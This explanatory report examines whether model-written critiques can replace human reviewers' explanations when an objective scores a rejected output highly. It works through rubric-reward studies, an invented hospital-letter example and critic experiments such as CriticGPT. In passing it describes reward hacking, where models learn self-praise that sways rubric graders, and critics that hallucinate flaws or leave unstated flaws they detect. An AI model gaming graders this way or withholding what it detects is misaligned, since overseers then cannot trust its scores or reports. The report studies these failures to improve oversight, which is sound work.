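# Model-written critiques as substitutes for human reviewers' explanations of rejected AI outputs

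## Why are explanations of rejected outputs wanted, and why ask a model for them?

Developers of language models can't judge every output by hand, so they write or train a scoring rule, called the objective. They use its scores to reward the model during training or to pick the best of several drafts afterwards. In this report, the objective is a weighted sum of separately scored considerations, such as accuracy or tact, called value dimensions. Sometimes a human reviewer rejects an output that the objective scored very highly, which we call a rejected high scorer. If the reviewer gives a reason, called a rejection explanation, the developers may learn what the objective left out and can add it. Writing these explanations takes people time and knowledge, so developers may want another language model to write them, but it isn't obvious that the model's text can serve the same purpose.

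### A score with something missing

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions, and one version of their reward is an example of a weighted sum. Each question had its own rubric of 7 to 20 weighted criteria, each serving as a value dimension. An "essential" criterion weighed 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3. A second model, the grader, marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the total weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

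In an invented example that will return in later sections, a hospital uses a language model to draft letters to patients. Its objective scores each letter from 0 to 1 on accuracy, completeness and reading ease, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One letter begins, "You have pancreatic cancer and it has spread to your liver." The letter is entirely correct, leaves out almost nothing and uses short sentences, so it scores 0.967, the highest in the batch. The reviewers refuse to send it, and one of them writes, "It breaks the news brutally."

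In symbols, the objective gives a letter $y$ the score

$$\hat U(y)=\sum_{j\in J} w_j\,s_j(y)$$

where $J$ is the set of scored dimensions, $s_j(y)$ is the letter's score on dimension $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight. What people actually want from the letter is that sum plus some terms nobody wrote down:

$$U(y)=\hat U(y)+\sum_{k\in K} w_k\,s_k(y)$$

Everything in $K$ is a missing dimension: people care about it and the objective does not score it. (Real preferences need not add up this neatly, but the sum is enough to show the problem.)

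Optimisation tends to leave unscored qualities, such as tact in a letter, worse than chance would. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a person who wants more of each of several attributes and a machine that maximises a score built on only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. They prove that if the optimisation settles anywhere, it settles where every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If some tact remained, the machine could give up a little of it and use the freed resources to increase a scored attribute. That would raise the score, so the optimisation could not yet have settled.

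The swap depends on tact having a drawback. In the letter, a sentence that prepares the patient takes up room and makes the text a bit harder to read. If tact had no drawback, the objective would neither reward nor penalize it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender with four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being) whose squares can sum to at most 100. The person values the sum of all four attributes. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Maximising only the sum of revenue and engagement raises each of those to about 7.1 but reduces the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

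How bad this gets depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can grow without limit if some omitted attribute can fall low enough and moving the world far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. The philosopher Sven Neth accepts the swap argument but thinks this condition misses the point. His *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a two-attribute case in which maximising one attribute alone ends at a true value of about 4.25. Someone who started with 3 of each attribute loses, while someone who started with 2 of each gains slightly, because the floor limits how much of the omitted attribute they can lose. Neth proposes a better condition, that the starting point already has some of an omitted attribute and that any state with the minimum of it is worse than the starting point.

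Hospital letters plausibly meet that condition. An ordinary letter from a tired doctor has some tact, and a letter with none is worse, however readable it is. But these results describe where optimisation ends up, not how quickly it gets there. A hospital that picks the best of four drafts is far from the limit, while one that trains its model against the score for weeks is closer.

### What a reviewer's explanation supplies

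*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues from the economics of contracts that misspecified rewards are a fundamental problem, not only a result of poor engineering. On that view, however carefully designers specify an objective at the start, it will always miss some dimension, so they need a way to repair it as they find the gaps.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a fix in their model. The person regularly changes the score to cover whatever they currently care about most, and under some further assumptions (chiefly that the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly) each step is an improvement. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and that they used a simplified score because this was difficult. Neth's more modest alternative is to optimise until things get worse, then stop and try to build a better score. The hospital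 can use rejections to decide when to stop, but to know what to put in the better score, it needs somebody to say what was wrong with the letter.

Ratings don't solve this problem. *HelpSteer3*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA (2025), points out that a low score for factual correctness may not show where the mistake is in a response of thousands of words, and that any fixed set of rating dimensions may not capture everything a person would say about a response. The team therefore collected free-text feedback.

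The reviewer's complaint, "It breaks the news brutally", is about one letter. To turn it into a dimension, the hospital rewrites it as a criterion that a grader can apply to any letter, which might be "the letter prepares the reader before it states a grave diagnosis". The hospital calls the resulting score "tact" and gives it a weight. The table shows the blunt letter and two others, and all its numbers are invented.

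| Letter | Accuracy | Completeness | Reading ease | Old score | Tact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.967 | 0.1 |
| Gentle | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.936 | 0.9 |
| Evasive | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.750 | 1.0 |

The gentle letter trails the blunt one by 0.031 on the old score and leads it by 0.8 on tact, so any weight on tact above about 0.04 puts it ahead of the blunt one. But a weight above about 1.9 puts the evasive letter first, which is very kind but never quite mentions the cancer. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Even a score that rises with every attribute people care about can have its maximum at a very bad point if it trades the attributes off wrongly. Their example is a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but gives up satisfaction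 entirely to make more meals. They show that such scores exist and make no claim about how often training produces them. Adding the right dimension to the hospital's score may therefore not improve it if the weight is wrong.

The reviewer's contribution here was partly to describe a flaw. The letter states the diagnosis in its first line without preparing the reader. Anyone can check this by rereading the letter, and it is true no matter who points it out.

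A reviewer's explanation is also evidence of what led that reviewer to reject the output. If a reviewer says they turned down a letter because "it breaks the news brutally", that is evidence that this flaw mattered to them. The same letter might have had a clumsy third paragraph that they noticed and didn't mind. A model can reach the same verdict as a reviewer for different reasons, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* with two sets of draft advertisements. A human expert marked one set down partly because it left out the product's name. A model also preferred the other set, but one of its reasons was that the emoji made that set more appealing. The model predicted the expert's verdict correctly, but that reason was worthless as an account of why the expert reached it.

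Finally, the hospital wants letters that people find acceptable, and a person who rejects a letter for being brutal has some authority over what counts as acceptable. This authority is partial, since one reviewer may be mistaken or eccentric. The *HelpSteer3* team used three to five annotators per task and found that the outliers tended to be wrong. But a model's objection lacks even this partial authority, because it is only a hypothesis about what people would find acceptable.

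Human explanations are also imperfect, because people explain themselves in the terms their instructions suggest. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports an early attempt to search reviewers' written reasons for considerations outside the scored attributes. A language model checked each reason for 24 factors, including politeness, empathy and persuasiveness. Factors close to the existing attributes appeared in 90.1 per cent of the reasons, and stylistic ones in only 5.9 per cent. The paper attributes this to its guidelines, which told reviewers to focus on substance. That may well be right, but if so, a reviewer who disliked a letter's tone might have written about something else.

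A model-written critique can name flaws in a rejected output, but the rest of the case for using it as a substitute depends on whether it can also stand in for the human reviewer's testimony and authority.

### Why ask a model

A critic model is a language model prompted or trained to state what is wrong with an output. Its written response to one output is a critique, which usually contains several objections. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, reads a question and an answer, mostly code, and writes comments that each refer to a quoted passage of the answer. If the critic wrote the output itself, as when the hospital's drafting model reviews its own letter, the critique is a self-critique.

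Suppose the hospital gives a critic the blunt letter and gets back three objections:

- The first line states the diagnosis with no preparation. This is true, and it is what the reviewer minded.
- The letter gives no date for the next appointment. In fact the date is in the second paragraph, so this is a hallucinated flaw, an objection to something that is not wrong with the output or not in it.
- The letter has "commence" where "start" would do. This is a nitpick: true, and too minor to affect whether anyone accepts the letter.

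A generative reward model reads two outputs, writes a critique of both and then picks the better one. Developers use its judgements as training reward. Unlike a grader with a rubric, it comes up with its own grounds each time, and these can also be trivial. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two messages to a friend who has lost his job. The model's critique is that "I'm so sorry to hear" might sound too sombre. The human critique is about the other message, which tells the friend not to stress and that everything happens for a reason.

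The main reason to use a model despite these objections is cost. For *HelpSteer3*, NVIDIA's contractors recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries, asked for 50 to 250 words on each response and forbade the use of language models. Shorter explanations are cheaper but contain less information. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a companion dataset, asked for only one or two sentences in support of each choice. At the expensive end, the human reviewers compared with CriticGPT spent a median of about fifty minutes on each code critique.

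Written human reasons are scarce, partly because they are expensive to collect. Most preference datasets record which of two outputs a person chose but not why, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. Gunjal and colleagues faced the same shortage with rubrics and had language models write them. In one comparison on a medical benchmark, a model trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8 per cent, about the same as the 35.9 per cent scored by one trained with machine-written rubrics. The machine-written rubrics were based on reference answers, which substituted for expert guidance. Without those answers, the score fell to 32.0 per cent.

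Reviewers also miss some flaws because they don't know enough to see them. McAleese and colleagues' human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python, but still sometimes lacked knowledge a task needed, such as familiarity with a particular software library. McAleese and colleagues consider this a basic limit on training from human judgements, and expect it to tighten as models improve. In the hospital, a reviewer who judges tone well may not know that two of the drugs in the letter interact. That reviewer's explanation would leave out the interaction, however careful it was, but a critic might catch it.

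If the hospital waits for human explanations and collects few, it may leave out a dimension that patients care about, and the model will keep writing brutal letters. If it instead adopts whatever a critic says, it will add spurious dimensions, which people don't care about or which rest on a false objection. For example, a dimension for plain verbs, based on the complaint about "commence", would be spurious if nobody minds the word, and it would compete with tact and completeness for the same few lines of the letter.

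## How does a critique become a new dimension of the objective?

The hospital could turn its reviewer's complaint into a tact score in one step, because the complaint was a single sentence and the reviewer had already picked out what mattered. A critic model returns several objections, and nobody has yet decided which ones matter, so converting its critique takes more steps. The hospital chooses an output, prompts the critic, splits the critique into separate objections, restates each as a general criterion, merges duplicates, sets weights and rescores its letters. Several research groups have automated these steps, and some let models make every decision.

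### The blunt letter, step by step

The hospital chooses the blunt letter because its reviewers rejected it despite a score of 0.967. Developers without a reviewer need some other sign that an output doesn't deserve its score, and they can look for one among the highest-scoring outputs. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used thousands of rubrics to reward a model on open-ended tasks and found that self-praise emerged during training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues describe the pattern in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025). An answer would announce that the advice it was about to give was the most relevant, and the grader would often mark the advice as relevant because of that sentence. Someone reading the top-scoring answers would probably notice this quickly, and could fix it by adding a criterion that deducts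 points for self-praise.

Disagreement between models can also identify outputs to critique. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, even strong graders using a rubric favoured answers that judge models without the rubric rated worse overall. An output that scores high on the rubric but is judged poor overall is worth sending to a critic, although in that case a model has rejected it, not a human reviewer.

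Next, the hospital prompts its critic twice and splits the two critiques into separate objections. It gets the same three objections as before and one new one.

| Objection | Check against the letter | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The first line states the diagnosis with no preparation | True | The letter prepares the reader before it states a grave diagnosis |
| The opening would shock most readers | True, but the same point again | (merge with the first) |
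| There is no date for the next appointment | False | The letter gives the date of the next appointment |
| "Commence" stands where "start" would do | True but trivial | The letter uses plain verbs |

The hospital has to split the critique into separate objections because a critique as a whole is neither right nor wrong. It also has to check each objection before restating it as a criterion. "The letter gives the date of the next appointment" is a sensible criterion, but it came from a hallucinated flaw. Someone who sees only the finished list of criteria can't tell that the blunt letter already gave the date.

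Turning an objection into a criterion also requires deciding how general to make it. "The letter does not begin with 'You have pancreatic cancer'" is too narrow, since an equally blunt letter about lung cancer would pass. "The letter is sensitive" is too vague, because the grader has to decide what counts as sensitive. Models seem to write criteria that are too lenient. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, compared rubrics from three models with a version that people had revised, on 200 training examples. The revised rubric was generally stricter, which suggests that people were mostly tightening criteria that were too permissive or too vague.

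The hospital's tact criterion has this fault. The evasive letter passes it trivially, so a large enough weight on tact put that letter first. A stricter wording would be "the letter states the diagnosis clearly, after at least one sentence of preparation". The evasive letter scores 0 on that, so no weight on tact can put it ahead of the gentle letter.

Merging removes the second objection in the table. It should probably also remove the appointment date, because the objective already scores completeness and a separate criterion would count the same thing twice. *AMARIS* (2026) addresses this with a permanent set of "anchor" criteria and a changeable set. It instructs the model that updates the rubric not to repeat an anchor in the changeable set, and to keep the maximum total reward the weights allow at or below 5.

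Setting the weight is harder, since neither the reviewer's sentence nor the critic's objection contains a number. Developers usually give the model some categories. In the guidance that Gunjal and colleagues gave their rubric writer, "essential" covers critical facts and safety checks, while "optional" covers nice-to-have style. A model that classified tact as style would give it a weight of 0.3, compared with 1.0 for a critical fact, though patients might well think tact deserves more.

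A criterion's weight also doesn't show whether the criterion separates the model's current outputs, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. If every letter already gives the appointment date, the criterion requiring it raises every score equally and changes no ranking, whatever its weight.

With tact weighted at 0.2, the gentle letter now scores 1.116 and the blunt one 0.987. The plain-verbs criterion is still on the list. The hospital can ask its reviewers whether they care about it and remove it if they don't, but a procedure without reviewers has no obvious basis for removing it.

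### What the critic gets to see

What a critique is evidence of depends on what the critic read before writing it. In the simplest design, the critic sees only one output. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write criteria from a single question and answer, taken from collections of mathematics and other reasoning problems. Human raters compared its criteria with a fixed nine-item checklist on 240 answers. On a five-point scale, the model's criteria scored 3.97 for relevance, against 3.33 for the checklist, and 4.24 for covering the answer's main failings, against 4.03.

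So criteria written with the answer in view fit it better. But the raters judged whether the criteria suited the answer, not whether anyone's acceptance of the answer depended on them. A critique of the blunt letter alone has the same limit. It is evidence of what the critic treats as a fault and, if its objections are true, evidence about the letter, but it doesn't show why the reviewers rejected it. A critic asked what is wrong with the gentle letter would probably name a fault too.

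The hospital could instead tell the critic that reviewers rejected the letter. This helps by directing the critic to look for a serious fault, but the critic will supply a reason for whatever verdict it is given. If the hospital told it that reviewers had rejected the gentle letter, it could write that the letter makes the patient wait until the third sentence for the diagnosis, and this would sound about as reasonable as the complaint about bluntness. Such a critique is a guess at the reviewers' reason, made up afterwards. Its agreement with the verdict is not evidence that the guess is right, because the critic was given the verdict.

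A model can justify a verdict after the fact even when no human has supplied one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RIGHTDIFF* that a model which writes criteria while looking at two answers often just defends the one it already prefers. When they make training examples, they hide the preference label from the critic and use it only afterwards, to discard evaluations that picked the wrong winner. This is a real test but an easy one, because a critic with worthless reasons would still pick the labeled winner about half the time.

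The remaining design gives the critic a pair of outputs and asks how they differ. The blunt and gentle letters contain nearly the same facts and differ mainly in the sentence of preparation, length and readability. If a reviewer prefers the gentle one, the reason is very likely one of these differences, which narrows the search considerably. But the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered or, if no person has compared the pair, which letter is better.

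Comparing two outputs also can't reveal a flaw they share. If the hospital's drafting model always opens with the diagnosis, a critic that only lists differences between its letters will never mention that.

### New criteria at every training step

Rezaei and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, built the pair design into training under the name OnlineRubrics. They observe that a rubric written in advance mostly lists what a good answer contains. In their example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and one criterion gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid gets full marks, and so does one that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The rubric doesn't cover either addition, and nobody would have thought of them before seeing the answers.

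At each training step, and for each prompt in the batch, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model in training writes a set of answers, and a control model writes a matching set. The control is either the original model before training or the version from the previous step.
2. A separate model, the extractor, compares the answers pair by pair and turns differences into new criteria with weights.
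3. A further model call merges criteria that overlap.
4. A grader marks each answer against every criterion, old and new, and the reward is again the weighted share that the answer meets.
5. Training makes answers more likely if they scored above the average for their prompt, and less likely if they scored below it.

The extractor must look for differences that the existing rubric does not cover, properties that make one answer better than the other, and signs of reward hacking, defined in the prompt as following the letter of the rubric but not its spirit. Every new criterion must come from one of the two answers, not from the extractor's own knowledge. The extractor gives each criterion a positive whole-number weight relative to the existing ones, and it may return an empty list.

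Rezaei and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as the extractor and GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, and trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Eight pairs per prompt yielded about eight new criteria after merging. The human-written rubrics for general prompts averaged 10.4 criteria, so machine-written criteria made up more than two-fifths of a typical final list.

The table shows results on four public benchmarks. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answer to a fixed comparison answer. GPQA (hard science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics) measure accuracy. All figures are percentages. In the last row, the control is the previous step's model.

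| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | GPQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0 | 50.0 | 34.7 | 79.2 |
| Human-written | 46.4 | 52.4 | 36.2 | 79.9 |
| Human-written, plus new ones from single answers | 48.1 | 51.1 | 33.6 | 78.3 |
| Human-written, plus new ones from pairs | 55.0 | 56.5 | 38.1 | 80.5 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 8 per cent over fixed rubrics comes from the gain on AlpacaEval, from 46.4 to 55.0. Much of that gain seems to come from longer answers. On the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, the same comparison goes from 28.0 to 30.4 (31.5 with the original model as control), and the untrained model scored 28.2.

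Criteria extracted from single answers did worse than criteria extracted from pairs, and on three of the four benchmarks they did worse than adding no criteria. But the extractor was given single answers from the original model, and none from the model in training. This second difference weakens the result as evidence for using pairs. A useful further test would extract criteria from single answers written by the current model.

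Using the original model or the previous step's model as the control also seemed to make little difference. The previous step's model is nearly identical to the current one, so most differences between their answers come from chance rather than training. If those pairs work just as well, the benefit probably comes more from contrasting any two answers than from detecting the model's drift during training.

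No person approves the new criteria. The extractor proposes them, a model merges them, and they enter the reward before the next update. The best sign that they reflect something people want comes from a test on held-out prompts, where the grader used only human-written criteria. Adding criteria from pairs of answers raised the score from 61.0 to 63.2 on general prompts and from 39.2 to 41.5 on science prompts. The gains were modest, and criteria from single answers raised the scores nearly as much, to 62.9 and 40.9.

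In one published example, a new criterion largely repeats one already in the human rubric. A user has the chemical glyoxal in the lab and wants an economical plan for making another compound from it, with the hazards identified. The human rubric gives 5 points for starting from glyoxal. The new list, made with the original model as control, adds 4 points for starting from glyoxal unless there is a strong reason not to. The merging step works only on the new candidates, so it could not catch the overlap, and the same requirement now counts nearly double.

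Another new criterion gives 2 points for discussing scale-up beyond the laboratory bench, which the user didn't ask about. A third gives 3 points for not switching languages halfway through. Some answers may have had this fault, but the extractor's prompt also contains a specific warning about language switching, and a critic can pick up concerns from its instructions, as a human reviewer can.

Starting rubrics still seemed to work better when humans wrote them. Rezaei and colleagues also trained on rubrics that o3-mini wrote in advance, and the resulting models did worse than those trained on human-written rubrics on seven of nine measures, including AlpacaEval (39.5 against 46.4). Gunjal and colleagues had found little difference between human-written and model-written rubrics, but their rubric writer had reference answers to work from.

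### How much a missing criterion can mislead training

Rezaei and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for adding criteria, which they call Proposition 1. As with the hospital's letters, the true value of an answer $o$ to a prompt $x$ is a scored part plus a missing part:

$$U(x,o)=w_E^\top f_E(x,o)+w_I^\top f_I(x,o)$$

Here $f_E$ lists the grades (0 or 1) on the explicit criteria and $f_I$ the grades on the implicit, missing ones, and $w_E$ and $w_I$ are their weights. The reward $R$ contains only the first term. Training moves the model's parameters $\theta$ along a gradient, the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Let $g_U$ be the gradient that the true value would give and $g_R$ the one that the rubric gives. Then

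$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert_2\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x)\rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

where $\pi_\theta(o\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $o$. The first factor measures how strongly the probabilities of answers respond to a change in the parameters. The second is the total size of the missing weights, ignoring signs.

The proof is short. The two gradients differ only through $U-R$, which is the missing part of the score. Subtracting that part's average changes nothing, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own answers. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then splits the difference into a product of the first factor and the standard deviation of the missing part. Since every grade is 0 or 1, the missing part can never be larger than the total missing weight, so its standard deviation can't be either.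 (The paper prints the last two steps as equalities. They should be inequalities, but the result stands.)

If tact is the hospital's only missing criterion and should have a weight of 0.2, the error in the gradient is at most 0.2 times the first factor. Adding tact with exactly that weight reduces the error to zero.

This is only an upper limit, and lowering it doesn't always lower the error. Suppose patients value a sentence of preparation at 0.2 and dislike an extra line of text by 0.2, and the two always occur together in the drafting model's letters. While the objective omits both criteria, they cancel and the gradient is exactly right. Adding only the preparation criterion cuts the missing weight from 0.4 to 0.2, but training now favors sentences that have no net value to patients. The proposition also assumes that people really hold each added criterion and that its weight is correct.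 A spurious criterion would add its own error.

### Sorting differences before writing criteria

An extractor that turns differences into criteria needs a way to leave out the unimportant differences. RightDiff, a generative reward model by Chen and colleagues, does this in a separate step. It lists up to six differences between the two answers, writes criteria from some of them, compares the answers on each criterion and then picks a winner.

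The critique labels each difference between the two answers as material or immaterial. A difference is material if it changes a conclusion, fails a requirement in the user's instruction, adds or drops required content, or creates a safety problem. Differences in style, wording, length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the instruction asks for them or the answers are otherwise identical in content. For each difference, the critique includes a short verbatim quotation from both answers, which makes invented differences easier to catch. Only material differences can become hard rules, and each hard rule must quote the part of the instruction that requires it.

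These rules would remove the complaint about "commence", but they might well remove tact too. "It breaks the news brutally" is largely a complaint about wording, and if the instruction was simply to write to the patient about the results, nothing in it required tact. RightDiff allows up to two looser "principles" for subjective matters, so tact could survive as one of those. But a missing dimension is often something nobody thought to put in the instruction, so a filter that depends on the instruction will tend to throw out the kind of consideration the hospital is looking for.

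To produce training examples, Chen and colleagues had a large model carry out the four stages separately. For the criteria stage, they gave it only the instruction and the list of differences, so it couldn't go back to the two answers and write criteria around whatever stood out. The separation is incomplete because the list quotes both answers. And the finished reward model does all four stages in one pass with both answers in view.

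After a first round of training on these examples, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R=R_{\text{out}}\cdot R_{\text{align}}$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the model picks the right winner and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{align}}$ measures how much of a reference list of reasons the model recovers in its differences and criteria. Each of the model's claims can match only one reference reason, and claims beyond the length of the reference list don't count. The reference reasons came from the large model's evaluations that passed the filter, which checked that the winner was right and the quotations were genuine. No person checked the reasons.

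Chen and colleagues ran ablations in which they changed one part of the reward at a time. These mostly concern what they call spurious correctness, which is how often the model picks the right winner without reasons that match the reference. After the first round of training, this was 11.5 per cent. Further training that rewarded only picking the right winner raised it to 21.6 per cent, and accuracy on RM-Bench, a test with misleadingly polished answers, fell from 73.5 to 71.8 per cent. Training with the full reward instead lowered spurious correctness to 5.1 per cent and raised accuracy to 76.1 per cent.

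Adding the two parts of the reward instead of multiplying them left spurious correctness at 10.2 per cent, since the model could still earn some reward for plausible commentary on the wrong winner. Without the limit on the number of claims, the model listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3, as expected if listing more differences earns more matches. In all of these variants, the answers were hidden from the large model while it wrote criteria, so whether hiding them helps remains untested.

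Chen and colleagues also compared RightDiff's reasons with those of human annotators. They took pairs from *HelpSteer3* on which the annotators agreed and had another model, Qwen3.7-Max, rewrite the annotators' explanations as lists of differences and criteria. RightDiff recovered 79.6 per cent of the core reasons on those lists, compared with 54.1 per cent for the version trained on winners alone and 42.1 per cent for a baseline that was only prompted to use the same format.

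The last figure is probably the most relevant to a hospital that plans to prompt an ordinary model and use its output. The first is encouraging, but it measures agreement with human reasons after a model had rewritten them. If an annotator wrote that a reply felt cold and the rewrite left that out, RightDiff could miss it without lowering its score.

### A model that writes its own criteria

In OnlineRubrics, the extractor is a separate model that never learns from the results. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu et al., 2026) trains one model both to answer questions and to write criteria. For each question, the model writes eight answers, then reads them alongside the existing criteria and proposes four sets of new criteria. A frozen copy of the model from before training rejects criteria that are false, unmeasurable, redundant or trivial, or that reward mere length or an irrelevant format. A separate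 grader scores the answers on the remaining criteria.

In one published case, a diabetic asks how to store insulin. The starting rubric rewards the general rule that opened insulin keeps for up to 28 days at room temperature, depending on the formulation. One of the model's answers adds that a particular long-acting insulin keeps for 56 days, and that cloudy insulin should be rolled, not shaken. The model turns these details into criteria worth 7 and 6 points. Comparing answers has thus added useful details for a patient that the starting rubric lacked. But because the criteria come from the model's own answers, a confident mistake in an answer could become a criterion that rewards it.

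The model earns reward for proposing criteria that pass the frozen copy's check, separate the current answers from one another, and produce scores similar to those from its other proposed sets. Separating answers is useful for training, but a criterion about the word "commence" would separate letters too. All four sets come from one model, so similar scores are only weak evidence of what people want. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that consensus does not establish correctness.

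The procedure carries forward the best set of criteria for each question in a memory that holds up to ten. It drops a criterion from memory once every answer satisfies it, to make room for new ones. If every letter in one of the hospital's batches happened to be tactful, the procedure would drop tact from the objective, and the drafting model could drift back to blunt letters until a new contrast restored the criterion. The hospital could avoid this by including tact in the starting criteria, which never change.

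On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version of the model scored 45.13 with EvoRubric and 38.89 with a fixed, machine-written rubric. Three annotators also compared answers to 50 medical questions without knowing which system wrote each one. Overall, they preferred EvoRubric's answer 42 per cent of the time, preferred the answer from a system with a separate, untrained criterion writer 28 per cent of the time, and rated the rest as ties. EvoRubric's advantage came mostly from concise, relevant answers. The other system won slightly more often on completeness.

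The same annotators audited the criteria in memory for 20 medical questions. After the last round of training, they judged 8 of 157 criteria (5.1 per cent) invalid. In a version without the frozen copy's check, 75 of 192 (39.1 per cent) were invalid, and that model scored 47.81 on a second medical benchmark, down from 49.25 before any training.

The check is worth having even though it comes from the same model, but it can't fully replace the annotators, whose verdicts it matched 78.5 per cent of the time. The share of invalid criteria grew with every round of training, from 1.1 per cent after the first to 5.1 per cent after the fourth, and nothing in the training loop removes the ones that the annotators found. "Valid" is also a fairly low bar, meaning that a criterion is true, measurable, new and not trivial. The annotators didn't report whether patients would reject an answer that didn't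 meet a valid criterion.

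## Do critic models find flaws that human reviewers miss?

Every procedure in the last section depends on a critic finding something worth turning into a criterion. The hospital already has human reviewers, so a critic is most useful for finding what they miss. Experiments since 2022 show fairly consistently that critics catch errors people overlook. Most are errors that anyone can check once someone points them out, such as a bug in a program or an omission from a summary. There is much less evidence that critics detect failures like the blunt letter's, where every statement is correct but people still object.

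### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They gave paid labellers a text, a question about one aspect of it (such as a story's setting), and a short summary that answered the question. The labellers had to list as many flaws in the summary as they could.

The critic was a language model that the team had trained jointly to answer the questions and to critique the answers. It had the same knowledge in both roles, so it could in principle report any mistake it could recognise. Labellers wrote the training examples, one of which criticises a summary for placing a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom is in a video game. Because the model learned by imitating such critiques, Saunders and colleagues thought it unlikely to write a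 kind of critique that no labeller would have written, though it could be more thorough than a person.

Some labellers worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could adopt or edit them. Those who saw critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. On summaries the model had written, labellers working alone found something to criticise 54 per cent of the time, and labellers with help did so 78 per cent of the time. The average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale.

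The labellers edited only 15.3 per cent of the critiques they adopted. This could mean that the critiques were good or that people accepted them too easily. To find out, the team had labellers write misleading summaries, each with a deliberately hidden flaw. Other labellers found the hidden flaw 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without. The people who had written these summaries then judged whether the listed flaws were valid. They accepted 71 per cent of the flaws that labellers listed with help and 73 per cent of those listed without. The extra flaws therefore seem to have been about as sound as the rest. (The judges were assessing criticism of their own work, but they were doing so in both conditions.)

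Labellers with the model's help found more minor, major and critical flaws, with the largest increase in minor ones. Most of the model's critiques were about omissions, and the rise in factual inaccuracies found was smaller. Anyone can check whether the summary mentions the video game, but whether leaving it out makes the summary bad depends on what the reader wants. In this experiment, the model pointed out the omission and a person decided how severe it was.

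Saunders and colleagues also asked whether the model reported everything it could detect. The model could write critiques and also give a yes-or-no judgement on whether a summary had flaws. The team had it write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing between them, using either the yes-or-no judgement or a human's rating of how severe the flaw in each critique was. Choosing by the yes-or-no judgement gave better summaries, and its advantage stayed about the same as the models grew more capable.

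So the model may detect flaws that it doesn't put into words. If that also holds for letters, a model could mark down the blunt letter and still write a critique about "commence". But the advantage could have other explanations. For example, the model may have recognised a careless labeller's writing style without knowing of any particular flaw. And in tests on addition and reading comprehension, picking by critique worked better.

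### CriticGPT and planted bugs

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT on people's ratings of its critiques, so it didn't only imitate critiques that people had written. A rater who hasn't spotted a bug can't tell that a critique missed it, so the researchers had contractors plant bugs. Each contractor added a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractor also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. The same contractor then compared several critiques of the edited code.

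Raters scored each critique separately on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick and whether it contained a hallucinated flaw. They also gave an overall rating. The separate scores show trade-offs that a single rating would have hidden. For example, a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim is probably more useful than one that makes two true but petty complaints.

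A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to score well on it. The team then added a search at the time of use. The search makes the model quote a passage of the code and comment on it, keeps the most promising of several attempts, makes it quote another passage, and so on for four rounds. This gives 28 candidate critiques. The search returns the critique $c$ with the highest value of

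$$r(c)+\lambda\,n(c)$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward model's score, $n(c)$ is the number of quoted passages and $\lambda$ is a bonus for length. Suppose one critique has three comments and a reward of 2.0, and another has five comments and a reward of 1.7 (invented numbers). With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the shorter one wins by 2.3 to 2.2. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the longer one wins by 2.7 to 2.6.

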